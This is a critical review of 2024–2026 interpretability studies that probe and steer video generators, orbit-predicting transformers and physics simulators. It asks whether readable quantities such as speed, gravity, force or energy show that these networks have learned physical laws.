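In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown through the air. They varied gravity between videos but kept it at only about a fiftieth of the Earth's, so that the thrown ball stayed in the air for the whole clip. All balls had the same density, so their masses could be inferred from their sizes. Without this, no probe could recover momentum from the video.

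The models received the first frame and a noisy latent of the whole clip. Kneifl and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the activations, keeping all frames of a video in the same fold. They compared pooling by averaging over every token with averaging only over a disc around the ball, which contained 1–2% of the tokens. As a baseline, they pooled the noisy latent and the compressed first frame in the same way. When they shuffled the targets among videos, the average $R^2$ was −0.056.

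The table gives $R^2$ when signal and noise are equally strong, averaged over ten layers. For collisions, the "ball" columns combine both balls.

| Quantity | Wan, whole frame | Wan, ball | Wan input, ball | Open-Sora, whole frame | Open-Sora, ball | Open-Sora input, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Rolling direction, one component | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
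| Gravity | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Launch angle | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Angle between the balls' paths | 0.33 | 0.54 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The results for CogVideoX mostly resembled those for Wan. Pooling over the ball gave much better scores for gravity, but pooling over the whole frame was better for total momentum. Heavier balls are larger and cover more tokens, so an average over the frame counts them more, roughly as the formula for total momentum does.

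Strictly speaking, the networks can only make information that is already in the input easier to read, although Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the models add information their input doesn't carry. The difference between probing the input and probing the activations was clearest at the highest noise level, where the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal. Probes on the input performed at chance there, while probes on the activations could already read the rolling ball's motion.

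However, pooling around the ball may give the probe information about the ball's direction that the network didn't encode. The researchers used the simulator to find the ball, so the choice of tokens depends on its true path. If a network's activations encode only where each token lies in the picture, averaging the tokens along that path still reveals the ball's average position. With the range of starting points and speeds in this experiment, average position alone would give an $R^2$ of about 0.65 for each component of the direction, even if the model's input were pure noise. Using the same tokens from the latent doesn't control for this, because the latent's values needn't encode their own location.

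Kneifl and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They tested a decoy disc that followed the mirror image of the ball's path, and probes on it could still read some information about direction, though less than probes on the ball. A probe on the whole frame gets no clue from the path, so its scores, though lower, are better evidence. For rolling speed in Wan, the whole-frame probe reached 0.78 on the activations and only 0.25 on the input. For gravity the scores were 0.13 and 0.06, so the claim that gravity is readable rests almost entirely on the probes around the ball.

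### Gravity from a single frame

Gravity can't be seen in a single frame because it is an acceleration. To test whether the models combine information from several frames, Kneifl and colleagues probed activations from one time slot. Probes on a raw video frame scored at chance. Probes on the clean latent reached an $R^2$ of 0.07–0.12, because each latent slot compresses several frames. Probes on the activations reached 0.41–0.81.

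The models do receive every frame at once, so they could easily have combined them. But the position of the ball is an alternative explanation for part of the score. A ball thrown upwards from height $z_0$ at speed $v$ is at height

$$z = z_0 + vt - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

after time $t$. The stronger the gravity $g$, the lower the ball tends to be late in the clip. With the ranges used in the simulation, height alone predicts gravity with an $R^2$ of about 0.2 halfway through and about 0.52 at the end. The raw frame couldn't reveal this, because pooling pixels around the ball discards its height. A network's activations might, if they encode position.

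Position can't explain a score of 0.81, or the 0.92 that Wan reached over whole clips, unless it enters through more complicated features. Conditional probing with the ball's position as the baseline would measure how much information the activations add beyond position. An untrained network would be another useful comparison, as *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) illustrates. The paper compared a network trained to predict simulated fluid flow with two controls trained without real physics, one on single frames and the other on artificial dynamics. Probes read fluid quantities from the controls at least as well as from the main network.

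The collision videos show how widely information spreads through a clip. Kneifl and colleagues probed time slots before a collision for the ball's speed after it. These probes reached 80% of the score of probes on the correct slots in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. The researchers call this anticipation, but the models didn't have to predict anything, because the noisy latent included the frames after the collision.

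### Why good scores didn't transfer

A probe trained on one scene may rely on details of that scene, so Kneifl and colleagues tested their probes after changing the floor pattern, the camera angle, the number of balls, or the object (a can instead of a ball), one at a time. Without adjustment, the probes around the ball had a median $R^2$ of 0.16, and 26 of the 57 scores were negative. The median correlation between predictions and true values was still 0.896, because most predictions were in nearly the right order but on the wrong scale.

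The researchers then used ten videos from the new scene to correct the scale and offset of each probe's predictions, leaving its weights unchanged.

| Model | Median $R^2$, original scene | Median $R^2$, changed scene after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.981 | 0.876 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.842 | 0.295 |

Open-Sora's activations still contained the information, since new probes trained on the changed scenes had a median $R^2$ of 0.89 there. The weights learned on the old scene were wrong for the new one. Suppose a network stores speed in one activation when the floor is wooden and in another when it is a checkerboard. A probe trained on wooden floors could predict speed perfectly in held-out videos with wooden floors but fail on a checkerboard. Rescaling its predictions wouldn't help, because it reads the wrong activation. Testing it on held-out videos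 from the original scene wouldn't reveal the problem, since they all have the same floor.

The noise level may have made Open-Sora look worse. Its activations became informative only when the input was fairly clean, but Kneifl and colleagues tested transfer at equal signal and noise. At that level, probes on Open-Sora's activations predicted direction no better than probes on its input. They may have been reading traces of the input, which change with the scene, rather than a direction the network had computed.

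Probes on the whole frame transferred much worse. After correction, their median $R^2$ was 0.773 when a can replaced the ball, but between −0.006 and 0.095 for the other three changes. A new floor alters most of the tokens averaged over the whole frame, but a disc around the ball contains much less floor.

### Steering a generated ball

Kneifl and colleagues also steered the generators. They took 52 random seeds for which the ball normally rolled left, then pushed the activations of one layer towards rightward motion during the first quarter of the denoising steps. They used an object tracker to determine which way the ball rolled in each new video. The table gives the percentage of balls that rolled right.

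| Model | Push to the right | Prompt asking for right | Push to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31 | 4 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence than another probe's reading. The pushes to the left are a useful control, but they also show how disruptive the method is. The ball should have kept rolling left in all of those videos, but the tracker detected this in only 77% of them for Wan, 50% for CogVideoX and 33% for Open-Sora.

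The steering also used different vectors from the high-scoring probes. Those probes read averaged activations, and pushing along their weights didn't work. Weak pushes had almost no effect, and strong ones ruined the video before the ball reversed. The successful pushes used a separate vector for every token position and time slot. These vectors could work by making the model place the ball further right in each frame, without changing a variable for direction of motion. The experiment also covered only left and right, so it isn't evidence that the models use speed, momentum or gravity in the form the probes read.

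### Readable layers and influential layers

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared where in a video generator physical plausibility can be read from the activations with where changing the activations has an effect. They ran the generation process backwards from a real video to noise and recorded the activations along the way. They used LTX-Video and smaller versions of Wan and CogVideoX.

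Averaged over two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, linear probes on Wan were 81.27% accurate, compared with 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. These scores are averages over all layers, which may put an encoder at a disadvantage if probes on the first third of its layers are close to chance. Punzo and colleagues found that a generator had a much smaller lead with linear probes, and that the encoders did better with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues also found that probes on the latents were at chance, and concluded that the generators construct the signal. Ghorbani traced the chance-level result to averaging the latent over time and space.

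The most readable layers were in the middle or later part of each network: layer 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. To measure each layer's influence, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video. They then ran the new video backwards and used a plausibility probe to score how impossible it looked. In Wan and CogVideoX, disturbing early layers had the largest effect. In LTX-Video, disturbing early or late layers had more effect than disturbing middle ones.

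So the best layer for a probe isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. The researchers suggest that early layers establish the physical structure and later ones make it easier to read. But intervening on an early layer could produce the same pattern through general damage, because every later layer depends on its output. The measure can't easily separate these explanations, since a plausibility probe may give a high score for "impossible" to a video that is merely distorted. Comparing the videos' loss of visual quality would help, as would showing that the probe doesn't always score equally distorted videos as physically impossible.

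They also probed for physical quantities, using simple two-dimensional videos of a ball in flight. At the best layer, the $R^2$ for the ball's initial position was at least 0.99 in all three generators. For its initial velocity, the $R^2$ was 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two.

### Position without velocity

The results for Wan 2.2 seem to contradict these. In *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) simulated 5,000 videos of objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding in realistic rooms. They averaged the activations of the tokens each object covered in each time slot, usually four frames long. They trained probes on 30 layers at five noise levels, then repeated the experiment on an untrained version of the network and with shuffled training labels. The table gives average scores, where "contact" means that the object is touching something.

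| Network | Position, linear ($R^2$) | Position, MLP ($R^2$) | Contact, linear (AUROC) | Contact, MLP (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.388 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.709 | 0.878 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| Wan 2.2, trained further on these videos | 0.785 | 0.924 | 0.837 | 0.864 |

With shuffled labels, the scores were close to 0 for position and 0.5 for contact. The untrained network is the more informative control. Training nearly doubled the linear probe's score for position, but an MLP probe could recover most of the same information from the untrained network's activations.

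The probes did much worse on velocity. The linear probes had an average $R^2$ of about −15, and the best of the 150 scored −1.5. MLP probes averaged −0.01 and reached 0.28 at best. Jain and Wu conclude that position is much easier to recover from Wan than motion is.

A score of −15 is more likely to reflect a failure in fitting the probes than an absence of velocity. Each linear probe had 3,072 weights per output and about 148,000 training rows. If the activations were pure noise and the rows independent, least squares would give an $R^2$ of about −0.02 on new data. Jain and Wu trained the probes with 20 passes of gradient descent, whereas Kneifl and colleagues standardised the activations and used ridge regression, which finds the best weights directly. The two experiments also differed in other ways:

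| | Kneifl and colleagues | Jain and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Mostly one or two balls on a plain floor or in the air | Everyday objects in eight realistic rooms |
| Camera | Fixed within each scenario | New angle in each clip |
| Main targets | Speed, direction or gravity over the whole clip | Velocity during one time slot |
| Pooling | Tokens around the ball, often over the whole clip | Tokens on the object, in one time slot |
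| Videos | 200 per scenario | 5,000 |

The camera may be the main reason for the low scores. Jain and Wu's targets use the coordinates of the room, so an object that moves right in the picture may be moving north in one clip and south in another. To convert motion in the picture into motion in the room, a probe has to multiply it by terms that depend on the camera angle, much as a disc's owner is related to its colour by a multiplication in Othello. If all camera angles are equally common, a linear probe can't predict horizontal velocity in the room from velocity in the picture, even if the network stores velocity in the picture perfectly. An MLP probe could in principle combine velocity and camera angle, but it also scores low, so the camera probably isn't the whole explanation.

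The objects also moved only briefly. A fall from 50–70 centimetres takes about a third of a second and the clips last two seconds, so the object was at rest in many time slots. During a fall, its speed changed by about 1.6 metres per second within a single slot. By contrast, the balls in Kneifl and colleagues' videos moved slowly throughout the clip. But changes over time can't be the main obstacle, because Kneifl and colleagues' probes could also read a ball's speed in each slot, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 in Wan's collision videos. Crowded scenes may also be harder for encoders. When Joseph and colleagues probed videos with several objects, the $R^2$ for each object's velocity stayed below 0.4.

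The high score for position also needs explaining, because the camera angle should make horizontal position just as hard to read. The probe may be relying on which room is shown. Objects in different rooms rest on surfaces at different coordinates, and the test videos used the same eight rooms as the training videos. A probe that identifies the kitchen could predict the coordinates of its worktop without locating the object, much as a probe for latitude could rely on the country. This would also help explain the MLP's score of 0.769 on the untrained network, whose random activations still reflect colours and textures. Scoring positions within one room, or relative to the camera, would show how much of the information is about the object itself.

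Jain and Wu also tested whether Wan uses the directions that carry position. They removed an average of 34 dimensions with iterative projection and measured how much worse the model became at removing noise. Its loss rose by 0.602, compared with 0.012 when they removed the same number of random dimensions and 0.023 for a control that removed equal variance. The equal-variance control is stricter than the random directions used in amnesic probing, so Wan's denoising clearly depends on the removed dimensions. But if some of them identify the room, removing them would also damage the model's representation of the walls and furniture, which would raise the loss because it was measured over the whole frame.

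## Does a readable force or energy show that a network has learned the law?

A planet's position and velocity at one moment are its state. The force on the planet is a derived quantity, which depends on its distance $r$ from its star and on the two masses. Newton's law of gravitation is the rule that connects them,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

and it holds for every pair of masses at every distance.

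A network can produce the right force in every training case without having this rule. Suppose every training orbit stays within 4 units of its star, and all the stars have the same mass. The network could then store a force for each distance up to 4, like a lookup table, and a linear probe might read that force perfectly. The table would be useless at a distance of 10 or around a star twice as heavy.

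| Claim about the network | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes the state | The planet's distance can be read | A probe, compared with one on the input |
| It encodes a derived quantity | The force can be read | A probe, compared with one given only the state |
| It uses that quantity | The force affects the predicted position | An intervention |
| It applies the law | The force is right for new masses and distances | Cases outside the training range |

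Tests of the last kind are rare. According to *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026), one gap in current methods is the lack of a test for whether the part of a network that implements a law works everywhere the law holds. The paper's example is a network that predicts radar signals from recorded human movement, where the Doppler law links frequency to speed.

### Forces from an orbit predictor

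In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network predicted the next positions from the positions so far. Its $R^2$ on new systems was above 0.9999. Repeating each planet's last position would also give a high $R^2$, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that method.

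They then fine-tuned the network, which means they continued training all its weights on a new task. The first task was to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, given the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions were poor. For comparison, an "oracle", a simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true state, predicted the force well.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 one-planet systems. They took five random samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit each sample. The five formulas were all different and nonsensical, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

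The predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas are weak evidence of five laws. All the samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. If the predictions followed a single complicated function, a search limited to short formulas could still return a different formula for each sample. The formula $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ is practically constant at 0.54 if $m_1$ is the planet's mass, which is at most a thousandth of the Sun's in these simulations. A search may return a constant when it finds no pattern.

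In the test on 9,000 systems, the force on a planet was also proportional to its mass, which the positions barely reveal because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. The planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000. The oracle received the masses, but the transformer had to infer their effect from two labelled forces in each test orbit. This can't fully explain the failure, though. In the solar system test, the researchers divided each planet's forces by the largest one, so the masses didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

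### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are usually consistent with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of those rules over others. Vafa and colleagues measure this tendency with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it changes the network's weights. When there is a finite set of states, such as the possible boards in a game, it works as follows:

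1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

If the network extrapolates from the state, two inputs that lead to the same state should get the same prediction in every repetition, and two that lead to different states should often get different predictions. Each property has its own score, from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicts 1 would give the same prediction for equal states but never distinguish different ones.

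For orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the planet's state. The researchers checked whether orbits with similar states got similar predictions and found only a weak relation.

They also applied the method to networks trained on Othello moves. Linear probes had read the board from such a network almost perfectly, and editing the board encoded in the network had changed its moves as expected. The new test used only different orders of the same ten opening moves, because different orders can produce the same board. The table also gives percentage accuracy on a separate task, learning which colour has more discs.

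| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0 |

The trained networks often gave different boards the same prediction, especially when the boards had the same legal moves. For the transformer, the score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks extrapolate from the set of legal moves, which is all that their training required them to predict.

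The explanation is plausible, but the last column of the table counts against a stronger conclusion. The untrained transformer did at least as well as the trained one on the two inductive bias scores, yet training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy on the disc-counting task by 20 points. The trained network evidently had something useful for computing facts about the board that the two scores did not detect. These results also don't conflict with the earlier probes and interventions, because a network can use the board to choose moves and still rely on other features when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

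### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the network, so bad predictions afterwards don't show what it encoded before. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested several ways of predicting force, using 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
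| Linear probe on the tenth layer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| MLP probe | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Activations hardly changed in the early layers but changed a lot in the deep ones. Among the units that changed most, the highest correlation of any single unit with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues call this the erasure of physical knowledge, but a fall of 0.15 is much less than erasure, and the information may have moved to other units. Training a new linear probe on the fine-tuned activations would be a more direct test.

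The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **Learning rate.** They fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 and used 0.0002 for the solar system. A higher rate changes the weights more at each step and can easily do more damage.
- **Data.** Their fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, whereas their description of the probe's training set has 10,000 trajectories from the varied original data. Some of the gap may therefore come from the data. The narrow range of stars also can't explain the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 9,000 varied systems.
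- **The last layer.** Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the earlier ones intact, but the correlation was still just 0.65. Damage to the deep layers can't explain that loss.

Other research suggests that fine-tuning often changes too little. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning seemed to add only a "thin wrapper" around what the network already represented.

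The objection is still right that a network may have encoded the force before fine-tuning even if it fails afterward. But a readable force doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues, because they tested what the network does when it learns a new task from limited data. If a layer holds many functions of a planet's position, a linear probe with enough labels can combine them into the force, even if the network has no tendency to use that combination.

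Internò and colleagues also ran a symbolic regression on their probe's predictions. The best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term. They call the sine term residual noise and conclude that the probe recovered the inverse-square law, but the sine term may be the larger part. If $r$ is in astronomical units, as in the original data, $0.1/r^2$ is only 0.001 at a distance of 10, while a sine can be as large as 1. In the simplest formula they found, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance. None of the formulas shown in their comparison explicitly includes either mass.

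The probe's labels were forces calculated from Newton's law. Some of the $1/r^2$ pattern in its predictions may therefore come from the labels, if the activations vary enough with distance for a linear map to fit those labels.

### A bound on the probe's error

Internò and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work on networks that predict well. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in a physical quantity over one time step of length $\Delta t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the network's average squared error in predicting the next state $x$. For the best fixed linear probe $W$, they derive

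$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W h - \Delta s\rVert^2\right] \le C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4).$$

$K$ measures how curved the quantity is as a function of the state. It is 0 for momentum, which is proportional to velocity when the mass is fixed, and positive for gravitational force. The argument uses linear approximations of both the physical quantity and the network's output step. If the activations linearly determine the change in the state, and that change almost linearly determines the change in the quantity, then a linear probe on the activations can approximately recover the change in the quantity.

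The bound supports weaker conclusions about the experiments than it seems to. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out a successful probe on a network that predicts badly. It also applies to the change in a quantity, while the probes in the experiments predicted the quantity itself at the next step. A conserved energy never changes, so a probe with all its weights at zero predicts the change exactly and meets the bound. The proof also assumes that the network's update is close to linear in its activations, which is much of what a linear probe is supposed to test.

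### Energy in simulated fluids

The fluid experiments used simulations from *The Well* (2024), a collection of 16 physics data sets. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state of a fluid, then trained linear probes to read the fluid's total internal energy from them. U-Nets process the fluid with local filters at several scales, and Fourier operators represent it partly as waves. For a red supergiant, a large, cool star with a churning outer layer, good prediction and readable energy were only loosely related.

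| Network | Error in predicting the next state | Average error of the energy probe |
|---|---|---|
| UNetConvNext | 0.02 | 18.2% |
| Classic U-Net | 0.09 | 25.6% |
| Fourier operator (FNO) | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Factorised Fourier operator (TFNO) | 0.04 | 92.5% |

Both Fourier operators predicted the fluid better than the classic U-Net did, but the probes on them were off by more than 90%. So a failed probe doesn't show that a network predicts badly.

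The symbolic regression for the best network gave $E \approx 1.45P + 0.42\,\rho v_r^2$, where $P$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density and $v_r$ is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. The researchers interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy, noting that it has the right units. But the search heavily penalised formulas with inconsistent units, so the units were likely to match anyway. Internal energy also excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term more likely stands for something correlated with internal energy.

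The two-dimensional simulation, in which hot and cold gas mix, is the clearest case of mistaking a readable state for a learned law. The internal energy is exactly 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the network's four inputs. The probe's predictions on the best network had a correlation of 0.83 with the energy, and symbolic regression gave $E \approx 1.48P$. The network only had to preserve the pressure for these results, because the probe could learn the factor of 1.5 from its labels.

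A linear probe on the raw input should then have been almost perfect, but its correlation was only 0.32, probably because it overfit. It had a separate weight for every number in the grid, or 65,536 weights for four variables at the listed resolution of 128 × 128. The full data set has only 9,090 frames, from 90 simulations of 101 steps each, according to *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025). The probe on the network used the same few weights at every grid cell and summed the results. A fair baseline would do the same with the raw input, using four weights. With a weight of 1.5 on pressure and 0 on the other variables, it would give the current energy exactly, and the energy one step later is probably close to that.

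In this simulation, the correlation was 0.81 after fine-tuning, almost the same as the frozen network's 0.83. So the collapse in the orbit experiment isn't a general effect of fine-tuning.

In simulations of a supernova, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. All the networks predicted the explosion badly, and no linear probe's predictions had a correlation above about 0.2 with the energy. The probe on the best network was off by 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hid the network's failure, because the network learned to predict energy during the test.

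This is their best argument, and the same worry led to control tasks for probes. Fine-tuning an untrained network would measure how much of the 0.71 came from the new training alone. But the probe's failure is less clear evidence about the original network. The energy in this simulation comes from a lookup table and isn't a simple multiple of pressure, so a linear probe could have missed it if the network encodes it nonlinearly. An MLP probe was off by 125%, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

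### Newton's forces or Kepler's ellipses

Before Newton, Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses without using forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked which description a network learns. They first found a problem with the network of Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins started out unrelated. A linear probe on the trained vectors predicted the coordinate with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that a network can't compute forces from such a poor representation of position. But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had precise information about position in some form.

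Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates and added some noise to make the predictions more stable. They varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes at the best layer.

| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

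They conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian network, which computes the force and takes one step, while a long context produces a Keplerian one, which fits an ellipse and continues along it. The long-context network also made more accurate predictions.

Yet probes can read both descriptions from both networks. A researcher who probed only the long-context network for force would have found an $R^2$ of 0.9 and might have called the network Newtonian. Comparing the networks is more informative than any of the four scores alone, because the unexplained variance in force falls from about 10% in the long-context network to 0.1% in the short-context one.

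It isn't surprising that each network contains both. Every star in this experiment had the same mass, so the planet's current position determines the force per unit of planet mass. The last two positions also determine the velocity and with it the ellipse. For example, if the star's mass times $G$ is 1, half the ellipse's length, $a$, follows from the distance and speed:

$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - v^2 .$$

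Accurate prediction alone can also make the force readable. If a layer holds the last two positions and the predicted next one, a linear probe can estimate the planet's acceleration from them, as it could for a ball from three stored positions. The estimate is poor for planets that pass close to the star, so this may not explain a score as high as 0.999.

The force and the ellipse always agree on real orbits, so researchers would have to separate them to find out which one a network uses. They could change the encoded force while leaving the encoded ellipse alone, then check whether the predicted next position changes. They could also give the long-context network a history in which a planet suddenly switches to a different ellipse. A network that relies on the latest positions should follow the new orbit at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should not.

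Even a successful test of that kind would not show that the short-context network has learned Newton's law, because it could have learned only the acceleration at each position around one particular star. When stars have different masses, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues, two positions aren't enough to predict the third, because the strength of the star's pull can't be worked out from them. The network would need a longer context, and Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts tend to fit ellipses instead.

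### Four criteria for a method

A mass on a spring is a simpler system with the same difficulty. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of such a mass from the earlier ones. They considered three methods that a network might use, each with its own intermediate quantity, and proposed four criteria for deciding between them:

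1. A probe can read the intermediate quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that encode it better make better predictions.
3. It explains most of the variance in some layer's activations.
4. Changing it in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

One candidate was the exact solution, which multiplies the current state by a matrix. For a spring without friction that oscillates at frequency $\omega$, it is

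$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1} \\ v_{n+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_n \\ v_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is called a matrix exponential. The other two candidates, a Taylor expansion and a multistep method that combines several earlier states, were approximations. The table gives summary scores for each criterion. The last row shows the share of networks that still did better than guessing after the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones predicted from the intermediate quantity alone.

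| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Intervention succeeds | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

A researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion would have found it readable and linked to good performance. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the network doesn't use the expansion. They generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and probes for the other two methods had similar scores on these and on the real networks' activations. Comparing rival methods is therefore an improvement on probing for only one.

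The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The matrix exponential had an $R^2$ of 0.54, only slightly above the multistep method's 0.51, and explained at most 16% of the variance in any layer. The researchers suggest that the networks may use a method they didn't test.

After training only on springs that oscillate before coming to rest, the networks could also predict the motion of springs with so much friction that they return to rest without oscillating. The formulas for the two kinds of motion look quite different, so a network that had memorised the shape of an oscillation should have failed.

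However, this success doesn't require learning the law of the spring. In both cases, one fixed matrix turns each state into the next. A network could estimate the matrix's four entries from the earlier states, as in a regression, and then apply the matrix again. This procedure would transfer because it works for any system with a linear rule and uses nothing specific to springs.

### Energy that a network encodes but may not use

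A network can predict a pendulum's motion from its angle and velocity without using its energy. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether networks that predict several physical systems use energy. They copied the activations along an energy probe's direction from one input to another and measured whether the output followed the copied energy. For a pendulum, the probe's $R^2$ was 1.00, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the predicted next state was −0.01. For an orbiting body, the two figures were 0.80 and −0.02.

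They then trained a new output layer on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum swings, which depends only on its energy. The same intervention now gave a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses energy. But the new output layer is nearly a second energy probe, so it is unsurprising that it responds to the first probe's direction.

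There are also two ways the correlations could be near zero even if the network uses the energy. Copying along a probe's weights may not change the energy as the rest of the network encodes it. And the energy is the same whichever way the pendulum swings, so a change in energy could push the predicted angle left as often as right and leave no correlation overall. The researchers recognise that the algebra of the output affects their measure. They also report that copying along the probe's direction changed the prediction no more than copying along a random direction did, which is better evidence that the network does not use the probe's direction.

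Steering can show that activations control a physical feature. In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied Walrus, a large network trained on many kinds of fluid simulation. They computed the difference between its activations in two kinds of flow and added it to the activations during prediction, which could make features such as vortices appear or disappear. This goes beyond reading a feature, but a vortex is a pattern in the fluid's state rather than a law governing it. Checking whether the steered flow still conserves mass and momentum would test the laws.

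Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, tested a conservation law more directly, using three networks trained on videos of a frictionless pendulum. Without using energy labels, Bao searched for a function of the activations that stays constant during each video but differs between videos. The functions found in the trained networks had correlations of 0.967–0.975 with the true energy. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so a high correlation can arise without training the network.

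In networks trained on a pendulum with friction, the search found no conserved function. This confirms that the search doesn't find conservation laws where none exist, although those networks may still encode the pendulum's decreasing energy.

The function stayed almost constant when the networks received a real frame at every step, as it should if it tracks the energy of a real pendulum, but it drifted when they continued a video by themselves. The networks encoded the energy, but their predictions didn't conserve it. Bao then corrected the drift at each step, which reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9–3.5% in the three networks. Holding a random function constant in the same way usually made the predictions much worse, with a median increase in error of 54%.

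The gain is small, and Bao measured it on the same videos used to find the function. In one of the three networks, the best random function reduced the error by 21.9%, far more than the energy-like function. The drift is the clearer result because it shows that a network can encode a conserved quantity without obeying the conservation law. Probing the network only on real videos would not have revealed the drift.
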